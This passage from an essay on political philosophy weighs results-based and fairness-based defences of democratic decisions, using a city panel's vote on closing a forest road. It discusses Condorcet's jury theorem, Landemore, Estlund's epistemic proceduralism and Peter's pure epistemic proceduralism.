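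The mathematics applies to people as much as to models, wherever its assumptions hold. If residents merely count how many of their neighbours favour closure and move towards the majority, talking won't make them more accurate on average. We can't tell from experiments on language models whether the residents on that panel do more than count.

Research on people has found some of the same failures. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. The cause may differ between people and models, but an organiser can look for the problem in the same way. The city could list the facts that each resident and witness brings before the panel meets, then check which facts appear in the panel's reasons. If the only resident who knew about a nesting site never mentioned it, the city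 would have found a fault in the discussion without knowing whether the road should close.

The city can also use the controls from these experiments. It could ask some residents to reconsider the question alone, as often and for as long as the panel discusses it, to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again. Other residents could read the panel's conclusions without its reasons. If they changed their minds as much as the panellists did, the panellists were probably influenced less by the arguments than by knowing what the majority thought.

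## Should a procedure be judged by its results or by its fairness?

If those controls showed that most panellists had followed the majority, the city would have little reason to think that discussion had improved their judgment. It might still have good reason to close the road, because both sides had their say, everyone had an equal vote, and the organiser had announced the rules in advance. A villager who wanted the road open may wonder whether a fair procedure is enough to oblige her to accept the decision, or whether she should accept it only if the procedure tends to get such questions right.

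Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in relation to democracy. Some judge a procedure by its results and call their view "epistemic", meaning that it concerns knowledge. They see a vote as similar to Rawls's example of a criminal trial, which is meant to find the truth but may fail. Proceduralists judge a vote by how it treats people. Many of them see it as closer to his example of a series of fair bets, where any result is fair if people reached it in the right way.

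### Voting as evidence

In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued that votes can't reveal what "the people" want, partly because majority preferences can go round in a circle, as they did for Ruth, Sam and Tess. The philosopher Joshua Cohen replied in 1986 that a vote can still be evidence about a question that has an answer. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, sets out the three elements of Cohen's account:

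1. There is a procedure-independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good.
2. A vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard. It does not express a personal preference.
3. People adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the correct answer.

On this account, a panellist who enjoys driving through the forest might still vote to close the road, because the question is what would be best for the city. If she loses, she has learned something, because the others were answering the same question. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whose work Cohen was interpreting, went further, holding that a citizen who loses a vote has discovered that she was mistaken.

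Cohen based his standard on Rawls's principles of justice, which include equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Someone who rejects those principles has no reason to favour a procedure because it tends to satisfy them. Cohen was already becoming sceptical of the approach while writing the essay, and he soon turned to a theory that gives public discussion a larger role.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

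The best-known reason to expect majorities to be right comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose one of the twelve panellists is ill, and the other eleven vote on whether to close the road. Assume that one answer is right, that the panellists decide independently, and that each has a probability p of choosing the right answer. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so its chance of being right is

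Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eleven. If each panellist is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, so voting makes matters worse.

Larger groups strengthen both effects. With 101 voters, the figures are 98 and 2 per cent. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent of the time if each is right 49 per cent.

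The city can't use the theorem or the votes to work out which of these cases it is in. Eleven people will split 7 to 4 about 31 per cent of the time whether each of them is right 60 per cent of the time or 40. The ecologists' agreement rates had the same ambiguity. To find out whether the panellists do better than chance, someone has to compare their answers with the right ones.

According to *Does this democracy work?* (Williams 2025), Robert Goodin and David Estlund have suggested looking for warning signs in the votes. If 98 per cent of people vote the same way, the theorem implies that the average voter is right either 98 per cent of the time or 2 per cent of the time. Neither is likely, so people have probably copied one another. If votes closely follow people's interests, the voters were probably not trying to answer the question. When neither sign appears, Goodin and Estlund presume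 that voters are competent and conclude that the majority was probably right. This conclusion depends largely on the presumption of competence. Williams objects that nobody presumes the public is competent at advanced mathematics, and political questions may be hard too.

Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that the losers can easily resist the theorem by taking the result itself as a sign that the voters were worse than chance. Suppose our villager is 90 per cent sure that closing the road is wrong, and thinks it equally likely that the panellists are each right 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. She then learns that they voted 7 to 4 for closure. By the rules of probability, she should stay exactly 90 per cent sure, because on her assumptions the vote is as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one. But she should raise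 her estimate of the probability that the panellists are worse than chance from 50 to 72 per cent.

### Landemore's argument from diversity

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more weight on the differences between people than on their numbers. She argues that people who think differently will often solve problems better than cleverer people who think alike. Nobody knows in advance which way of thinking the next problem will need, so the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample.

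The argument draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, people take turns improving a plan, each starting where the last one got stuck. Two road engineers who want to protect the owls might both stop at speed bumps because they trained in the same methods. A third engineer with the same training would add nothing, but a farmer who knows less about roads might suggest closing the road only at night, and a nurse might add a gate that ambulance crews can open.

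The theorem needs strong assumptions. Everyone must rank the plans in the same order, so that they all recognise an improvement, and someone must be able to improve the current plan whenever it is not the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion is close to trivial once we grant such assumptions. The assumption about ranking also fails on the questions where a city most needs help. If the panellists disagree about how much access matters, someone else may think the farmer's improvement makes the plan worse.

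It is also hard to tell whether a real group meets the conditions. Williams worries about "Trojan horses", self-interested proposals presented as public-spirited. For example, a ferry company that would profit from the closure might pay for a campaign about owls. Diverse people who talk freely can spread a deceptive argument as easily as a good one, and we can't tell whether it turned a correct result into a wrong one unless we know which result was correct. Williams makes the same point about the 2016 Brexit referendum. Many voters may have believed misleading claims about the cost of EU membership, which is some reason to distrust the vote but doesn't settle whether the majority chose wrongly.

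### What evidence could both sides accept?

Suppose a researcher shows that panels close more roads when they deliberate than when they don't. A conservationist will see this as evidence that deliberation works, while a villager will see it as evidence that deliberation fails. Both are being reasonable, because they disagree about which outcomes are right.

Defenders of the results-based view hope to avoid taking sides. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, compares this aim with how scientists justify a research design. A good argument for the design of a drug trial can't assume that the drug works. Researchers can defend assigning patients at random and hiding who received the drug because experience with other drugs has shown how trials go wrong otherwise. Believers and sceptics also usually agree on what to measure, such as how many patients survive.

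Ingham asks whether anyone can defend democracy by its results if disagreement about laws and policies is permanent, and concludes that a convincing argument of this kind would have to presuppose answers to divisive political questions. The comparison with trials suggests why. We learned which trial designs to trust by checking them against results that both sides accepted, and there may be no such results for questions such as access versus wilderness.

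Peter (2016) argues in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* that the results-based defence of democracy undermines itself. In Peter's example, a town must decide whether to build a bridge, and the only question is whether it would be stable. The town engineer can answer that, so a vote would be pointless or even dangerous. More generally, Peter argues that if someone has the authority to say which decision is correct, the town should follow that person, and the decision won't be democratic. If the town votes anyway, it needs a reason other than the quality of the results.

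The dilemma works for the bridge because the person who could check the voters' answer could also replace them. But an organiser who has last spring's nest counts can use them to test several panels without knowing how many nests there will be next spring. The old counts can then justify relying on a panel without making it redundant. The organiser has no past answers about how to weigh access against wilderness, so Peter's argument still applies to that part of the decision.

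Peter thinks the jury theorem can escape the dilemma if the argument starts from the fact that nobody can say what the correct decision is. But then people have reason to defer to the vote because no individual has a better claim to know, not because anyone has shown that the vote is likely to be right.

### Failures that everyone recognises

One reply relies on people's agreement about which outcomes are worst. Williams examines Estlund's version, which starts from a list of "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. If a procedure avoids these, Estlund takes that as evidence that it performs well on other matters too. There is some evidence about which procedures avoid the primary bads. The economist Amartya Sen, for example, argued that democracies with a free press do not suffer major famines.

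Williams objects that people disagree about what belongs on the list and about whether a particular event counts. Some think the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a primary bad, while others think it was a lesser evil or no evil at all. A strict list will make some reliable governments look unreliable, and a lenient one will lead to the opposite mistake. Scoring each government on both lists doesn't solve the problem, since somebody will always want a stricter or more lenient list.

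This objection matters less when we compare two procedures than when we grade one. If one procedure leads to fewer wars, fewer famines and fewer epidemics than another, it does better on any list of these outcomes, and nobody has to decide whose list is right. The objection still applies when one procedure leads to fewer wars and the other leads to fewer epidemics.

The second objection is harder to answer. People may take great care to avoid a famine but very little over other decisions, so a good record on disasters may not extend to ordinary matters. The transfer argument raises the same issue, with nest counts rather than catastrophes as the example.

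Another reply is to use a standard minimal enough that both sides already share it. The political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck suggests asking only whether a decision improved on the existing situation, not whether it was the best one possible. If a country's economy is growing too slowly, for example, people may disagree about whether tax cuts or public spending would help more, but still agree that either would be better than doing nothing.

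The forest panel's organiser could turn this idea into a test. Suppose everyone wants fewer dead owls and a faster ambulance, and nothing else is at stake, but people disagree about which matters more.

| Option | Owls killed each year | Ambulance time to the village |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the road as it is | 30 | 40 minutes |
| Close it at night, except to ambulances | 10 | 40 minutes |
| Close it completely | 0 | 70 minutes |
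| Pave it | 45 | 25 minutes |

Leaving the road as it is would be a mistake by anyone's standard, because closing it at night saves owls without delaying any ambulance. Any of the other three options could be best, depending on how a person weighs owls against ambulance delays.

The organiser could set forty such problems and count how often panels choose an option that everyone has reason to reject. If this happened twice with deliberating panels and eight times with the independent baselines, the conservationist and the villager could both accept the result as evidence that discussion helps people avoid clear mistakes. It would not show that the panels choose well among the remaining options. A panel could avoid every option that everyone has reason to reject and still decide to pave every road, which the conservationist would think disastrous.

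### Learning from thermometers

Williams doubts that either results or procedures can serve as a fixed starting point, and compares the problem to one early scientists faced. To trust a thermometer, they had to know what temperature it should show, but to know the temperature, they needed a thermometer they could trust.

The scientists got out of the circle gradually. According to the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, whose history Williams follows, they first relied on their own sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that some fluids expand when they get warmer. They built instruments on that basis and used the boiling point of water to mark a scale. With these instruments, they found that boiling water doesn't always have the same temperature, so they switched to the steam above it, which was steadier. At each stage, they used one standard they only partly trusted to correct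 another.

Evaluators of democratic decisions could do the same. If research showed that an election was well informed but led to a disastrous war, they would have to reconsider one of those judgments. The method makes their judgments more consistent, but Williams accepts that it can't show how close they are to the truth. Evaluators also face a problem that chemists didn't, because citizens who hear that their democracy works badly may stop voting carefully, while a thermometer stays just as accurate when people lose faith in it.

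### Treating people as equals

Proceduralists think it is a mistake to begin by looking for evidence about results. Some of them, including the philosopher Thomas Christiano, think democracy is valuable in itself because it treats people as equals. The villager and the conservationist disagree about the road, each has reasons, and neither has a right to overrule the other. An equal vote respects both without anyone having to establish who is right.

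In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter (2008) defends a view of this kind against philosophers such as Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, who value political equality only as a means to good outcomes. One of her arguments borrows Sen's distinction between people's well-being, which others can promote for them, and their agency, which involves forming goals of their own. Suppose a planner could predict exactly what the panel would choose and do it without asking anyone. The residents would get the same road but would have had no part in deciding their city's priorities.

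Peter also argues that people often don't know what they need until they discuss it. The panel might begin by arguing about whether to open or close the road, then realize that the village is most worried about the ambulance. Peter thinks disagreement can be valuable because it shows people aspects of a problem that they don't yet understand well. Someone who assumes that the right outcome already exists, and that voters merely have to find it, will tend instead to treat continuing disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong.

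This leads her to "pure epistemic proceduralism", the view that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that is fair both politically and as an exchange of knowledge. The second kind of fairness draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who thinks a community produces knowledge only if it meets four conditions. Its members must have places to criticise one another's claims, they must respond to the criticism, they must have public standards for judging claims, and they must not give anyone's opinion more weight merely because that person is rich or powerful.

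A procedure can have one kind of fairness without the other. If the panel gives every member a vote but ignores what the villagers say about the road because they have no degrees, it is politically fair in one sense but unfair as an exchange of knowledge, and we can see that fault without knowing the outcome.

In the 2016 paper, Peter offers a further reason to value the exchange. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes £26 and the other gets £28. Both should become less sure of their answers until they find a mistake. If one of them had said £280, more than the whole bill, the other could ignore it. Peter thinks that many political disputes are like the first case. For example, well-informed people who have studied the same data disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment, and neither side can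 show that the other has made an error. Peter holds that they then owe one another a response, whether or not responding makes their beliefs more accurate.

However, it is hard to explain this without appealing to accuracy. The friends should take each other seriously because each is as likely as the other to be right. Moving towards an equal's view tends to improve accuracy because averaging cancels some of their separate errors, though it will sometimes make a particular belief worse. If it usually made beliefs worse, it would be much less clear why anyone should do it.

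### Why not flip a coin?

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks why a city should hold a vote if fairness is what matters. Flipping a coin is much cheaper, and it is also fair, since everyone is equal in having no influence over the result. Yet few people would think that a coin flip gave them much reason to obey a law. Estlund concludes that we want a procedure to consult people's opinions because we expect those opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent.

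A proceduralist might answer that the coin flip leaves out discussion, so Estlund also describes a random choice made after discussion. The panel deliberates for two days, and then the chair picks at random from the options that anyone still supports. In another version, which Estlund calls "Queen for a Day", the chair picks one citizen at random to make the decision. Everyone has the same chance of being decisive, and popular options are more likely to win.

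These procedures are equally fair by the simple standard of equal influence, but they differ in how often they are right. Here are the figures for eleven panellists who choose independently between two options:

| How the panel decides | Each panellist is right 60% of the time | Each panellist is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| One panellist, chosen at random | 60% | 40% |
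| Majority vote | 75% | 25% |

Anyone who prefers the vote for its results assumes that the panel belongs in the first column. If it belongs in the second, the coin gives the best results of the three.

Peter replies that choosing an outcome is only one purpose of deliberation. Deliberation also shapes what people want and which options they consider, and a coin flip does neither. This is a good answer to someone who would replace the whole procedure with a coin flip, but it is less effective against flipping a coin after the discussion, when everyone has already had the chance to learn. Peter accepts a weaker form of the objection, that theories based purely on political equality don't explain what people gain from deliberating. Her own theory is meant to explain this.

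Another reply is that ignoring everybody's opinions equally is a poor way to respect them. The villager may accept losing to her neighbours' considered opinions but not to a coin, even if she thinks both were wrong. Schwartzberg develops a similar account, called "judgment democracy". In this account, votes still express judgments about what the community should do, as Cohen thought. They count because each citizen's judgment deserves respect, and they don't have to match an independent standard of correctness.

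Estlund would ask why we should count moral judgments at all unless we hope to bring some intelligence to the question. One reasonable answer is that people can be entitled to a say in matters that affect them without being good at deciding them. Parents, for instance, don't have to prove that they choose schools better than chance before choosing one for their child. But anyone who gives this answer gives up the claim that the vote finds better decisions, and the coin flip remains a serious problem for anyone who makes that claim on the basis of fairness alone.

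People sometimes want a decision made by coin toss. When two families have equal claims to the last permit, a majority vote wouldn't seem better to most people. A coin toss seems wrong for the road because most people believe some decisions about it would be worse than others.

### Better than chance, in terms everyone can accept

Estlund's position lies between the two camps. He argues that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong, but only if the procedure that produced it has some tendency to produce correct decisions. More exactly, it must be possible to defend, in terms acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, the claim that the procedure is the best, or close to the best, of those that do better than random choice.

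Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains the idea with a jury trial. A jailer who believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent should not open the cell, and a neighbour who believes that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. The verdict has moral force even when the jury is wrong, but it would have hardly any if the court had chosen it at random. People have reason to respect the verdict because the evidence, the cross-examination and the jury's deliberation make it more likely to be right.

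The word "qualified" excludes some objections. For example, a person who believes that one race should rule the others can't defeat a justification merely by rejecting it. But qualified people can still be mistaken, which is why Estlund doesn't give power to experts, even if some people do know best. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Others can reasonably doubt who the experts are, so being right about what to do doesn't give a person the right to rule.

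The losers may also keep their opinions. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim written on it, and we know that 999 of the claims are true. Someone draws a card that says assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund doubts that this gives us good reason to adopt that view if we don't see for ourselves why it is right. The villager can likewise obey a reliable panel without sharing its opinion, whereas Rousseau would have expected her to admit that she was wrong.

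The middle position requires less of a procedure than Rousseau did, but it still needs evidence that the procedure does better than chance. Estlund has said that we don't know whether voters meet the jury theorem's 50 per cent threshold. Instead of a test, he lists conditions under which discussion should help: everyone may take part, participants are sincere, they judge arguments without regard to who makes them, they have varied experience of life, and so on. The list doesn't name anyone as wiser than anyone else, but it requires participants to accept a shared conception of justice, and the villager and the conservationist may not have one. Peter objects that someone must still be able to say which procedures come closest to the truth, which leads back to the problem of the bridge.

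Even a panel that clearly met Estlund's standard might have gained nothing from deliberating. Suppose the panel is right 65 per cent of the time after two days of discussion, and the independent baseline is right 75 per cent of the time. The panel does well above chance, so its decision might well deserve obedience, but discussion has made its judgment worse. Chance is therefore a reasonable comparison for deciding whether a procedure has any authority, but not for deciding whether deliberation improves judgment.

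### Two claims that need different support

The city may want to claim that its panel's decision is legitimate, so the losers should accept it and the city may enforce it. It may also want to claim that deliberation improved the panel's judgment. Either claim could be true without the other. An official who closed the road by secret decree might happen to make the right choice, and the villagers would still have good reason to protest. A panel might treat everyone fairly but judge badly because it trusted a faulty survey.

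Fairness may be enough for legitimacy, especially if the losers had an equal say and can reopen the question later. But a claim that judgment improved needs a standard by which the later judgment is better than the earlier one. The standard can be partial. It might cover only the traffic figures, or only the options that everyone has reason to reject, as long as the city doesn't claim more improvement than it can show by that standard.

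Several philosophers would reject this separation. Rousseau, Arneson and Wall would say that fairness can't determine whether a decision is legitimate, because that depends on how good its results are. Arneson and Wall's ideal is an equal distribution of benefits, and they would accept less political equality to bring society closer to it. Estlund would agree that fairness is not enough, though his requirement is more modest.

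Peter would object from the opposite side that, if an exchange of reasons has value of its own, a panel can do better as a group of thinkers without producing better outcomes by any standard. Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, similarly hold that the epistemic value of deliberation comes from the process of giving reasons, and they deliberately leave out any test of its results.

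Followers of the philosopher John Dewey, such as Elizabeth Anderson, would question whether we can describe the right outcome apart from the inquiry that leads to it. They think of democracy as a continuing experiment, in which people try a solution, hear from those it has harmed and try again. On their view, the villager's continued protest is useful information about whether the closure has worked. Peter admires much of this view, but objects that people can judge whether a policy has solved a problem only if they share some goals, which they sometimes don't.

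The Deweyans' objection leaves room for evidence, because an experiment can fail in ways that people notice. If the city adopts Peter's standard instead, it can tell the villager that the panel heard and answered her objections, and that may be a good reason for her to accept the decision. But the city would still have to compare forecasts with what happens to owls before it could tell her that the panel's forecast about them is now more accurate.
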